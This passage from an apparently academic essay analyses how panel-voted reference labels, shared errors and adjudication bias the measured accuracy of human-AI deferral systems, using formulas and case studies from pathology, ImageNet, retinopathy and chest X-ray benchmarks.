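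At least one of the two therefore also always matches the reference label, so a rule that always chose the one that matches would reach 100% without the model. In a hospital, two pathologists will sometimes both be wrong about the same slide, but this test never counts both as wrong.

On MiceBone, the collection of bone-fibre images, eight annotators labelled everything and no one's vote weighs as much. Nguyen and colleagues report measured accuracies on the test images from 79.1% to 87.6%, with an average of 84.5%. (Zhang and colleagues give the range as 84% to 86%, which leaves out the weakest annotator.)

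If the label is the majority vote of these eight, with ties broken at random, the size of the advantage depends on how the annotators err. If they err independently and are each right about 85% of the time, including an annotator's own vote in the label raises their score by about one point. If instead all of their mistakes come from images on which every annotator chooses between two labels at random, about 43% of the images would have to be like that to produce an average score of 84.5%. The annotators' true accuracy would then be about 79%, nearly 6 points below their score. The real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases.

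Preferring one annotator also helps less when all eight are similar. Given complete training labels, a basic deferral method preferred the annotator who matched the training labels most often, at 86.59%. That annotator scored 84.45% on the test images, while another who was 0.05 points behind in training scored 87.56%. In a further MiceBone experiment, with 30% of the training annotations removed, sharing the work evenly gave better results overall than letting the system choose freely.

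### Unanimous test sets and majority-vote experts

Keeping only the test images on which all annotators agree, as in Chaoyang, improves the labels. If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, the majority label is right in 89.6% of all cases, but in 98.5% of the cases where all three agree.

Even so, the comparison between people and models gets worse. Every panel member now scores 100%, because the filter has removed every case in which a panel member disagreed with the label. An equally accurate outsider scores about 79%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 21.

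On such a test set, a deferral system's accuracy can only rise or stay level as coverage falls. The accuracy-coverage curve still shows how well the deferral rule finds the model's errors, but not whether the expert would have corrected them.

Pitawela and colleagues test three simulated pathologists on Chaoyang's unanimous images, and working with the model lowers the third's accuracy from 99.6% to 99.3%. They interpret the drop as a risk of helping near-perfect experts. To guard against it, they pair a person with the model only if the model scores higher than the person on a small labelled sample, which it does for only two of the three pathologists. Whether the third pathologist gets help therefore depends on a score based partly on that pathologist's own votes.

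At the other extreme, the expert is the panel itself, like the majority-vote expert in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper. If the test label is the same majority vote, a system that defers every case scores 100%.

The paper does not state how the researchers formed the Chaoyang test labels, so it is unclear whether the scored expert's own vote was part of them. Their later work uses the majority vote, which suggests that it was. But they also report that their method beats the single-expert methods at every level of human effort on every benchmark, including the comparisons with the majority-vote expert. If the test labels were the majority vote, that expert would always score 100%, and no method could beat it at full deferral. Either the test labels were something other than a plain majority of the three votes, or the claim is false at full deferral.

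The majority-vote expert also requires more human work than the comparison shows. The researchers count it as one person per image, although three people had to label each image to produce its answer.

Their own method can combine the model's answer with those of up to three annotators, which raises a milder version of the same problem. Two matching votes are a majority on a panel of three, so if a system consults two panel members and they agree, their answer is the reference label, whatever the image shows.

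### Taking the expert's vote out

The easiest remedy is a leave-one-out reference, a label computed from all panel members except the expert being scored. It requires no new annotation. In the example with p = 0.8, the expert is scored against the other two annotators, who disagree with each other on 32% of cases. If the researcher drops these ties, the panel member and an equally accurate outsider both score 76%. If the researcher breaks them at random, both score 68%. The panel member no longer has an advantage, but these scores are lower than the true accuracy of 80% because two annotators make a weaker reference than three.

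We can work out what would happen on Chaoyang from Zhang and colleagues' published accuracies (91%, 88% and 99%) if we assume that there were no three-way splits. The table shows the results.

| Pathologist | Matches the majority of all three | Share of images on which the other two disagree | Matches the other two when they agree | Matches if ties are broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 13% | 90% | 84.5% |
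| Second | 88% | 10% | 87% | 83% |
| Third | 99% | 21% | 99% | 88.5% |

The third pathologist's score depends heavily on how ties are handled. Dropping them keeps the score at 99% but excludes the 21% of images on which the first two pathologists disagreed. Breaking them at random keeps every image and lowers the score to 88.5%, which is the average of the third pathologist's rates of agreement with the other two. The third pathologist ranks first either way, but random tie-breaking reduces the lead over the other two from 8 and 11 points to 4 and 5.5.

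Neither dropping ties nor breaking them at random is clearly right. Dropping them removes mostly difficult images, which a deferral system is meant to pass to an expert. Breaking them at random adds noise to the labels of those images and penalizes an expert who labels them correctly. Researchers could report results for both methods, along with the share of images that are tied.

A second drawback is that each expert is scored against a different reference. The first pathologist is scored against the second and third, for example, and the score of a system that uses all three pathologists combines results from three references. The measured gain over the model alone is still meaningful if, on each case, the model is scored against the same reference as the system. For a case that the system sends to the third pathologist, the researcher would score both the pathologist's answer and the answer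 the model would have given against the first two pathologists' labels. Cases that the model keeps add nothing to the gain, because the system's answer is the model's answer.

The training labels need the same treatment. A system that learns from a consensus including every expert's vote will favour the experts who most influenced that consensus, even when the test is fair. Training on CROWDLAB labels may strengthen this tendency, because CROWDLAB gives extra weight to annotators who seem trustworthy.

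The other remedy is to have one group of people answer the deferred cases and a separate group supply the reference labels. All experts are then scored against the same reference, and an odd number of annotators in the second group prevents ties when there are two labels. In the running example, if three new annotators with p = 0.8 supplied the reference, the expert and the model would both score 74%. This requires three more labels per case.

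A large panel can be split without collecting more annotations. On MiceBone, for instance, five of the eight annotators could vote on the reference label while the other three serve as experts. If annotators err independently and are each right 85% of the time, the reference label would be right on 97.3% of images, compared with 98.8% when all eight vote. The split would leave fewer experts to choose from, but the researcher could repeat the test with other splits to see how much the result depends on who votes on the label.

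On Chaoyang, the only such division is one pathologist against two, and the two can again tie. A larger separate panel would need new readers.

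## How reference errors change the measured gain from deferral

A separate panel keeps the scored expert's vote out of the reference label, but the panel can still be wrong. A wrong reference label distorts the scores most when the model or the expert has made the same mistake, because that mistake is then counted as correct. Deferring to humans looks better than it is if the expert shares more of the panel's errors than the model does, and worse if the model shares more.

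### A formula for measured accuracy

Suppose a task has two labels. Let a be the true accuracy of whoever answers, model or person, q the true accuracy of the reference label, and c the share of cases where the answer and the reference are both wrong. If both are wrong, they must be the same label, so an answer matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong.

Both are wrong on a share c of the cases. To find how often both are right, start with all the cases, subtract the answerer's errors (1 − a) and the reference's errors (1 − q), and add c back, because the subtraction removes those cases twice. That leaves a + q − 1 + c. Adding the c cases on which both are wrong gives

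measured accuracy = a + q − 1 + 2c.

The outsider in the previous section had a = 0.8 and q = 0.896, with independent errors, so c = 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.0208. The formula gives 0.738, which rounds to the 74% found there.

Now compare the expert with the model on the cases that a system defers, with a, q and c all referring to those cases only. The same reference marks both of them, so q − 1 cancels:

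measured advantage of the expert = (a_expert − a_model) + 2(c_expert − c_model).

The system's measured gain is this advantage multiplied by the share of cases deferred, because the cases the model keeps add nothing to the gain.

A wrong reference label changes the measured gain only where the expert and the model disagree, because when they agree they are both marked right or both marked wrong. When they disagree on a two-label task, one of them is right, and a wrong reference label gives the point to the other. If the expert was right, it is counted as one case behind the model instead of one case ahead, and this difference of two cases produces the factor of 2.

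When everyone errs independently, c = (1 − a)(1 − q), and the measured advantage is the true advantage multiplied by 2q − 1. A reference that is 90% accurate shrinks a true advantage of 10 points to 8. The sign reverses only if the reference is wrong more than half the time. Independent errors therefore make the effect of deferral look smaller than it is, whether deferral helps or hurts. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows a similar contrast between random and systematic errors in a simulated regression whose true effect was 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62. Labels from two annotators who were more accurate overall, but whose errors were systematic, pushed the estimate further from the truth and in the opposite direction.

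With more than two labels, two wrong answers can differ. Let s be the share of cases on which the answer and the reference are wrong in the same way. Then s is at most c, and

measured accuracy = a + q − 1 + c + s,

so the expert's measured advantage is the true advantage plus (c_expert − c_model) + (s_expert − s_model). With two labels s equals c, which brings back the first formula.

### A better specialist with a worse score

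Suppose a system defers 1,000 cases to a specialist who gets 950 right. The model would have got 850 right, and the panel's reference label is right on 900. The model learned from the same panel's labels, and it and the reference are both wrong on 90 cases. The specialist's errors are independent of the panel's, so the specialist and the reference are both wrong on only about 5.

| | Specialist | Model |
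|---|---|---|
| Right, and the reference is right | 855 | 840 |
| Wrong, and the reference is wrong | 5 | 90 |
| Right, but the reference is wrong | 95 | 10 |
| Wrong, but the reference is right | 45 | 60 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Measured accuracy | 86% | 93% |

The specialist's true advantage is 10 points, but the measured advantage is 10 + 2 × (0.5 − 9) = −7 points. Of the 140 specialist answers scored as errors, 95 were correct and the panel's label was wrong. If the deferred cases make up 30% of the test set, deferring them raises the system's true accuracy by 3 points but lowers its measured accuracy by 2.1 points.

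Having more labels reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a task has four labels, and the model and the reference give the same wrong label in 60% of the cases that both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that average for pairs of language models on one leaderboard. If the specialist matches the reference's wrong label only by chance, a third of the time, the measured advantage is about −4 points.

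The bias can also favour humans. If the two columns are swapped, the expert trained in the panel's own department and is 85% accurate, while the model learned from another source and is 95% accurate with independent errors. Deferring then lowers true accuracy by 10 points but appears to raise it by 7. Counting the expert's own vote in the reference label also favours the expert, because it raises c_expert directly. Both biases are present on a benchmark like Chaoyang, where the pathologists voted on the labels and the model learned from such votes. Nobody can tell from the measured scores alone which bias is larger.

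The example is close to the worst case. The answer and the reference cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate of the two is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) make this point about language models that check each other's work in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of cases if the errors are independent, and on at most 5% if they are not. By the formula, an answerer who is 90% accurate would score 86% at the first rate and 95% at the second against a reference that is 95% accurate. In the specialist's case the limit is 10%, and the example uses 9%. But the measured gain changes sign well below that limit, once the model and the reference are both wrong on more than 5.5% of the deferred cases.

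### Where shared errors come from

Some cases mislead almost everyone. For *When Majority Voting Fails*, Sun and Dance (2012) paid online workers three cents each to translate Chinese idioms into English, with 30 workers for each of five idioms. They asked for the real meaning and warned against literal translation. For every idiom, more than 85% of the answers were wrong, and the most common answer did not match the correct translation. For an idiom that means attempting something beyond one's ability and failing, 70% of the workers wrote "Like a dog fails to draw a tiger".

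One of the five is debatable, because the most common answer for an idiom about achieving two things at once was "Two birds with one stone", which any English speaker would understand correctly. The other four are real failures. A deferral system that sent these idioms to a bilingual expert would lose a point each time the expert explained one correctly, while a model that translated word by word would score well.

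Thirty more workers would presumably have made the same mistake, but asking a different question helped. When Sun and Dance showed workers pairs of existing translations of the tiger idiom and asked which was better, the correct one won within five rounds. But workers tended to prefer the right answer in only 5 of 12 experiments, which covered that idiom and three puzzles and had them choose among two, three or four answers at a time.

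Misleading questions also lead language models to wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using that vote as the reference label would mark the best model wrong on some questions it answered correctly.

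Ambiguity has a similar effect on people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models human annotators' labelling errors and finds that the errors vary much more between documents than between annotators. Annotators departed from the consensus label more often on ambiguous documents. Yet annotators who judged their own labels reported fewer mistakes on these documents, so asking them to check their own work may not uncover these errors.

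Shared instructions and training can also lead annotators to make the same mistakes. If a hospital teaches all its radiologists to disregard a certain faint shadow, five of them will miss it as reliably as one. The way a labelling tool presents a case can also cause shared mistakes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares annotators who saw a proposed label with annotators who saw none. Seeing the proposal made annotators more likely to confirm it on some image collections, but the effect was weak or absent on KITTI, a collection of street scenes. If the proposals come from a model, this kind of labelling copies some of the model's mistakes into the reference.

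The same concern applies when language models supply the reference labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd for Ground Truth Approximation in Content Analysis* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) uses the majority vote of eleven models where human labelling is impractical. It recommends models from different developers to reduce correlated errors, and does not take agreement as proof that a label is valid. Models from different developers may still make similar errors if they all receive the same prompt. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking label quality, lists shared prompts and evaluation criteria among the causes of similar errors, alongside shared model families and training data.

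A model can acquire a panel's errors most directly through training. If a panel regularly calls early arthritis healthy, a model that fits the panel's labels well will do so too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes this concern and has data that can be used to look for it: 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, a classifier trained on that collection's labels, and a new panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. If the classifier had learned the collection's mistakes, it should have agreed with the original labels where the new panel rejected them. It agreed with the original labels on only 17 of the 28 images where the panel rejected them (61%), compared with 18 of the other 22 (82%).

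This is only weak evidence against the worry. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier would miss exactly eight cases of arthritis and raise seven false alarms, judged by the original labels. As they acknowledge, a set built this way cannot show how much the classifier's errors normally overlap with those in its training labels.

### How often errors coincide

Two accurate answerers will be right together most of the time even if they have nothing in common. If each is right on 95% of cases and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 90.5%. Researchers therefore often use error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define as

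κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The observed overlap is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and the expected overlap is the share that independent errors would produce. A κ of 0 means that the observed overlap equals the expected overlap, and a κ of 1 means that the two are always right or wrong together.

On a two-label task, an answerer's observed overlap with the reference is its measured accuracy, so published values of κ can be used directly in the specialist example. The model's expected overlap with the reference is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, and its score of 0.93 corresponds to a κ of 0.68. The specialist, whose κ is 0, scores lower than the model once the model's κ exceeds 0.36.

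*LAION-C* (2025) reports κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people. Pairs of people have somewhat higher κ, averaging 0.489 among the ten observers in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), though individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

If the specialist's errors resembled the panel's as much as these observers' errors resembled each other's, and the model's κ lay anywhere in the *LAION-C* range, the specialist's measured lead would be between 5 and 11.5 points. The true lead is 10 points, so the specialist would still correctly score higher than the model. But if the specialist's errors were independent of the panel's, a model at the top of that range would score about 2 points higher than the specialist. The risk of wrongly ranking the model first is therefore greatest when the specialist sees things the panel does not, which is a good reason to defer to that specialist.

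These values come from studies that compare models with individual people, and a model trained on a panel's majority votes is likely to resemble that panel more closely. Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong label each party chose. For tasks with many labels, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) adds a second measure: how often both parties gave the same wrong answer on the images they both got wrong, also corrected for chance. The two measures correspond to c and s in the formula.

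People and models can also make errors on different kinds of questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). Eighteen models showed the reverse order, with 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. If a human panel labelled tasks like these, its errors would mostly lower the model's measured accuracy and make deferring to people look better than it is.

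Language models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

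Goel and colleagues found a real case of the reversal in the specialist example. They asked a large Qwen model to judge other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored against an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the judge marked free-text answers. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

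Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a judge from another model family did little to reduce shared errors. They tested 15 models on pairs of true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The lower correlation made little difference because this share also depends heavily on each model's own error rate.

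### What the deferral rule learns from the panel

Reference labels used in training affect both which cases the system defers and how it scores afterwards. If the panel supplied the labels, Mozannar and Sontag's optimal rule defers a case when the expert's measured advantage on similar cases is positive, and that advantage includes the term 2(c_expert − c_model).

Suppose the 1,000 deferred cases in the example make up 30% of a larger test set. On the other 70%, the reference is always right, the model is 95% accurate and the specialist is 90% accurate. A rule trained on true labels would leave the 70% to the model and defer the 30% to the specialist, for a true accuracy of 95%. Measured against the panel's labels, the model beats the specialist in both groups, by 95% to 90% and by 93% to 86%, so a rule trained on those labels defers nothing and has a true accuracy of 92%.

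The system that never defers scores 94.4% against the panel's labels, and the better system scores 92.3%, so the test would not reveal the loss. A researcher choosing by these scores would pick the worse system, and could cite as a further advantage that it needs no specialist.

The training loss has a similar effect because it rewards deferring when the expert matches the label. Mozannar and Sontag's method also has a setting that gives less weight to cases where the expert matches the label, so that the classifier concentrates on the cases the expert gets wrong. But a specialist who correctly overrules the panel is marked wrong in the data, so this setting makes the classifier give extra attention to learning some of the panel's mistakes.

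*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies the case where the same people supply the training labels and answer the deferred cases. For example, a company might ask its own employees to label job applications and later to decide the difficult ones. During training, the system raises the weight of experts who match the group's combined answer and lowers the weight of the others.

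Keswani and colleagues analyze a case in which most of the experts are always right about applicants from one group and guess about applicants from another, while the remaining experts have the opposite weakness. If three quarters of the experts are in the majority, picking one at random gives 87.5% accuracy for the first group and 62.5% for the second. They prove that further training on the combined answers does not narrow this gap. The experts who understand the second group keep being outvoted on it, so the system cannot learn that they are right.

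A little outside information about which experts to trust can help a system trained on their combined labels. In a simulation with two experts, each reliable on one type of case and mostly wrong on the other, training on combined labels reached 60% accuracy. When the system started with a slight preference for the right expert on each type, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one run reached 92%. The benefit was much smaller in a simulated moderation task with 40 experts, where accuracy was 82% with such hints and 79% for committees chosen at random. Majority-vote labels might have hidden these improvements, which the researchers could see because both tests had known true labels.

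### Models that are more accurate than the panel

An answerer who is always right shares no errors with the reference, so a = 1, c = 0 and the measured accuracy is q. Against a reference that is 90% accurate, perfect answers score 90%, 3 points below the flawed model in the example. By the formula, an answerer can score above q only if it shares more than half of its errors with the reference.

Once a model is more accurate than the reference, its highest possible measured accuracy falls as it improves, because each shared error it corrects becomes a disagreement with the reference. The shared error rate c cannot exceed the model's error rate, 1 − a, so the measured accuracy is at most 1 − (a − q). If q is 90%, a model that is 95% accurate can score at most 95%, and one that is 98% accurate can score at most 92%.

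This can make deferral look useful when it no longer is. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on the deferred cases, with errors independent of the panel's, and an expert is 90% accurate and makes the same error as the panel on 6% of them. Against the panel's labels, the model scores 88.4% and the expert 92%. Deferring appears to raise accuracy on these cases by 3.6 points but actually lowers it by 8.

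Kim and colleagues observed the ceiling in real data when they used one model's answers to mark other models. Each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that agreement with the panel is a lower bound on accuracy if, when the panel is wrong, the answerer is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. On a two-label task, this means being right on more than half of the panel's errors. The specialist in the example is right on 95 of the panel's 100 errors, so the measured 86% understates the true 95%. The model is right on only 10 of them, so its measured 93% overstates its true 85%. The paper uses the bound to argue that some language models already outperform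 the average annotator, but the condition is least certain to hold for models trained on the labels of the people they are compared with.

For deferral, the relevant q is the reference's accuracy on the deferred cases, which are often the ones that annotators disagree on. If a reference is wrong on 33 of 1,000 test cases, and 30 of those errors fall among 300 deferred cases, it is 96.7% accurate overall but only 90% accurate on the cases that determine the gain.

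The knee X-ray study shows how much of a measured benefit can come from disputed cases. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students diagnose arthritis with and without the classifier's advice. This is advice rather than deferral, but the scoring problem is the same. Against the collection's original labels, advice raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The new panel considered 23 of the 50 images too unclear to diagnose. On the other 27, scored against the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not distinguishable from no change in the main analysis.

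The researchers also used the original labels to compare each student's answers just before and just after seeing the advice. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on the unclear images and by 2.5 points on the clear ones, so nearly three quarters of the net improvement came from images that the panel had declined to classify. This doesn't prove the original labels wrong, because the panel members agreed poorly before they discussed the images, and the original labels gave a similar estimate of the benefit on the 27 clear images. The result depended mainly on whether the unclear images were counted.

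### What causal estimates correct

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* treats deferral like a medical treatment. For each deferred case, it defines the effect of deferring as 1 if the expert matches the label and the model does not, −1 if the model matches and the expert does not, and 0 otherwise. The average over the deferred cases estimates how much deferring helped them. The paper proves that the usual gain in system accuracy equals this average multiplied by the share of cases deferred.

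This method corrects a weakness in the usual score, which mixes how many cases the system defers with how much each one benefits. On CIFAR-10H, deferring every image raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. Deferring only about a tenth of the images raised accuracy on those images by 26.5 points, but raised the whole system's accuracy by only about 2.7. The method can also measure effects within subgroups. On the chest X-rays, deferral improved measured accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points, while the smaller effects for female patients could not be distinguished from zero.

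When an auditor cannot see what the model would have answered on the deferred cases, the paper compares cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it. This comparison assumes that the expert's accuracy and the model's accuracy do not jump at the threshold, and the paper recommends several checks of that assumption. The estimated effect applies only to cases near the threshold.

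All of these estimates measure success as agreement with the label, so errors in the label affect them. If a panel supplied the label, the estimated effect on a two-label task is the true effect plus 2(c_expert − c_model). Adding test cases narrows the confidence interval around that sum but does not remove the second term. The recommended checks would not detect this term either, because they test for sudden jumps, and reference errors that gradually become more common as cases get harder do not produce one.

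The paper's Galaxy Zoo results illustrate the problem. The reference label is the majority vote of 30 volunteers, and the "expert" is one volunteer drawn at random from the same 30 for each image. The estimated effect of deferring was negative at coverages below 0.70. Above that, it was positive but not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that deferral would not improve on full automation.

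That conclusion holds for predicting the crowd's vote, which a model trained on majority votes can easily do better than a single volunteer. But the model may not be better at classifying galaxies. When the chosen volunteer notices a faint disk that the model and the majority miss, the estimated effect of deferral is −1 even though the volunteer is correct.

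## Correcting test labels by expert review

If the Galaxy Zoo volunteers could talk, the one who noticed a faint disk could point it out and the others could look again. Medical researchers often settle disputed labels through this kind of discussion, a form of adjudication. Other researchers audit finished test sets for wrong labels that nobody questioned at the time.

### How review differs from voting

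*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes two common alternatives to majority voting. In one, two annotators label every case independently, and a third, usually more senior, decides the cases they disagree on. In the other, three or more annotators label independently and then discuss the disputed cases until they agree, so everyone learns how the others labelled a case and why.

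Discussion helps most with signs that are easy to overlook but easy to confirm. Suppose three radiologists each spot a certain kind of hairline fracture with probability d, independently, and never see one that isn't there. The majority reports the fracture with probability

3d²(1 − d) + d³.

If they discuss the case, and anyone who saw the fracture can convince the others, they report it with probability

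1 − (1 − d)³.

With d = 0.4, radiologists find 35% of these fractures by voting and 78% by discussion. They find fewer by voting than one radiologist would alone. In a deferral test, an outside expert who correctly reported such a fracture would be marked wrong 65% of the time against the majority vote and 22% of the time against the adjudicated label.

Discussion has less to offer when all three radiologists see the same shadow and disagree about what to call it.

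### Audits of image collections

Discussing every label in a collection of 50,000 photographs is impractical, so auditors often use a program to pick out suspicious ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a classifier's predictions to flag labels that were probably wrong, which people then checked. Across ten widely used test sets, the estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It was about 6% for ImageNet and about 0.5% for CIFAR-10, which supplies the reference labels for the CIFAR-10H deferral experiments.

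Removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but less so for deferral, which also depends on how models compare with human experts. Models trained on the same labels tend to share similar numbers of errors with the reference labels, so the bias mostly cancels when researchers compare them with each other. It may not cancel when they compare a model with a human expert, who may share far fewer or far more errors with the reference labels.

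The deferred cases are also an atypical sample. The same study found that on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. A deferral rule can easily produce such a rise among the images it sends to the expert, because hard images are more often mislabelled.

Two other audits of ImageNet appeared in 2020. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues collected new labels and found that recent gains in model accuracy were substantially smaller on these than on the old ones. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar and colleagues had five trained people label 40,000 images, allowing several correct labels for each, and then tested the same people's accuracy. Only that year's newest models matched the best of the five, and on classes of objects rather than animals,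 people were still 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model.

A test that selects for hard questions can also collect wrong labels. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, includes only expert-level questions that leading models had failed. A correct model appears to fail whenever the answer key is wrong, so this filter favours questions with wrong keys. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. A later review by the exam's own team, which also covered health questions, found that experts disagreed with about 18%. Both figures are far above the error rates for ImageNet, and the difference between them shows that reviewers can also disagree about how many labels are wrong.

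### Voting and adjudication on the same retinal photographs

Krause and colleagues compared the two methods on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in those discussions graded the same photographs.

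The published counts show that discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs (6%), making it more severe on 97 of them. The final grades included 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 that it had graded as completely healthy. It had also wrongly reported moderate or worse disease on 10 photographs.

A reader who always gave the adjudicated answer on whether disease is at least moderate would disagree with the majority vote on 35 photographs, only 2% of the total. But if a deferral rule sent this reader the hardest tenth of the photographs and all 35 were among them, the reader would score 81% against the majority vote on the deferred cases despite making no mistakes.

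Adding more voters did not help. The majority vote of all six doctors missed 32 of the 210 cases, more than the three specialists missed by themselves, and the majority vote of the ophthalmologists alone missed 34.

A specialist also looked into why the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade in 193 cases. The most common cause, at 36%, was an overlooked microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. The same dust spot appears in many photographs, so it can mislead voters in the same way each time.

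Some of the disagreements that discussion resolved were about the grading criteria. The specialists found that the written definitions left unclear boundaries between grades, and they agreed on more precise definitions than doctors normally use. For a related condition, macular edema, some of them had been counting deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina, while the study's protocol set the limit at one. A vote would have combined grades based on different limits. An adjudicated grade can therefore differ from a competent doctor's grade because the panel adopted a stricter convention, even if the doctor made no mistake.

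Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of their model against both references. The table gives the area under the curve for moderate or worse disease, which is the probability that the model ranks a random photograph showing disease at that level above a random one without it.

| Model | Against the specialists' majority vote | Against the adjudicated grade |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
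| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the final model's lead over the second is more than three times as large against the adjudicated grade (0.026) as against the vote (0.008). A researcher relying on the vote might have concluded that the last round of improvements was hardly worth the effort.

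Shared errors probably explain part of this. A microaneurysm could fill a single pixel or less in the earlier model's low-resolution images, so that model would tend to miss the same small signs as the voters and be marked correct. Another possible reason is that the researchers chose the final model's settings using other photographs with adjudicated grades, which may have fitted it to the specialists' conventions.

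### The NIH chest X-rays

The chest X-ray labels that deferral researchers use come from *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019). According to the documentation from Google Cloud, which distributes the labels, three readers first interpreted each X-ray independently, knowing only the patient's age and the direction of the view. Majkowska and colleagues drew these readers at random from 11 certified radiologists for each of the 1,962 test images, and from 13 doctors, some still in training, for each of the 2,412 validation images.

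If all three readers agreed, their label was final. In the review rounds for disputed X-rays, the readers could not see who had written the earlier labels and notes. If they still disagreed after the fifth round, the majority decided. The trade publication HealthExec reports an overall consensus of 97%, so this was rare.

*Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) reports that four radiologists from outside the panel read the images for the comparison with the model, so the original study did not score panel members against their own labels. The radiologists' scores also depended heavily on the cases. They found about 79% of collapsed lungs in the NIH images but only 52% in images from a group of Indian hospitals.

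Deferral researchers, however, appear to have used the panel's readings. The released file lists each reader's label next to the adjudicated result, and Zhang and colleagues count an average of three labels per image, too few to include the four comparison readers. Mozannar and colleagues say explicitly that their target is a consensus of the annotators and that their "human" is one of those annotators, drawn at random for each image. Nguyen and colleagues' system therefore almost certainly defers to a radiologist who was on the panel for every X-ray he or she read.

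That radiologist matches the adjudicated label 99% of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues' three experts match what they call a majority vote 89%, 94% and 80% of the time. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the experts and the images differ too. The 99% comes from 2,350 images read by one busy radiologist, while the other three figures come from a changing group's readings of the whole collection.

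Both results could come from the same readings and the same label. Three readings of each of the 4,374 images make about 13,100 readings, and the busiest radiologist supplied 18% of them. If that radiologist matched the label 99% of the time and everyone else about 85% of the time, the average would be 87.7%, the same as the average for Zhang and colleagues' experts.

The documentation does not specify which round the released readings come from, but Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that they are the first, independent readings. In the last round, the readers agreed on about 97% of images, so last-round readings would match the final label about 99% of the time on average. The released readings match it 87.7% of the time on average. If Nguyen and colleagues used the same file, their radiologist's first opinion was nearly always the one the panel settled on. The radiologist may have been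 an outstanding reader, or may have written persuasive notes.

The spread in accuracy among the three experts is also odd. If the readings of each image were in random order, the first, second and third would be about equally accurate. A gap of 14 points over thousands of images cannot be chance, so the order must depend on something else, perhaps the readers' identification numbers. Each "expert" is then a mixture of several radiologists, some of whom appear mostly in one position.

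These scores still do not settle whether Zhang and colleagues used majority or adjudicated labels. Let s be the share of images on which the three readers first disagreed, and f the share of those on which discussion overturned the majority. With two possible labels, a disputed image costs the panel one error if the majority's label stands and two if discussion overturns it, so

average accuracy of the three readers = 1 − s(1 + f)/3.

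An average of 87.7% means that s(1 + f) is 0.37. With majority labels, f is 0, which gives the 37% disagreement calculated earlier. If adjudication overturned a quarter of the disputed majorities, f is 0.25 and the readers disagreed on about 30% of the images.

Other labels for NIH images come from different doctors than the ones being scored. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* labels 420 X-rays by the majority vote of three specialists in chest imaging, and compares the model with nine other doctors who read the same X-rays. The reference is still a plain vote, but none of the nine doctors is scored against a label that includes their own vote.

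### Whether a second panel would agree

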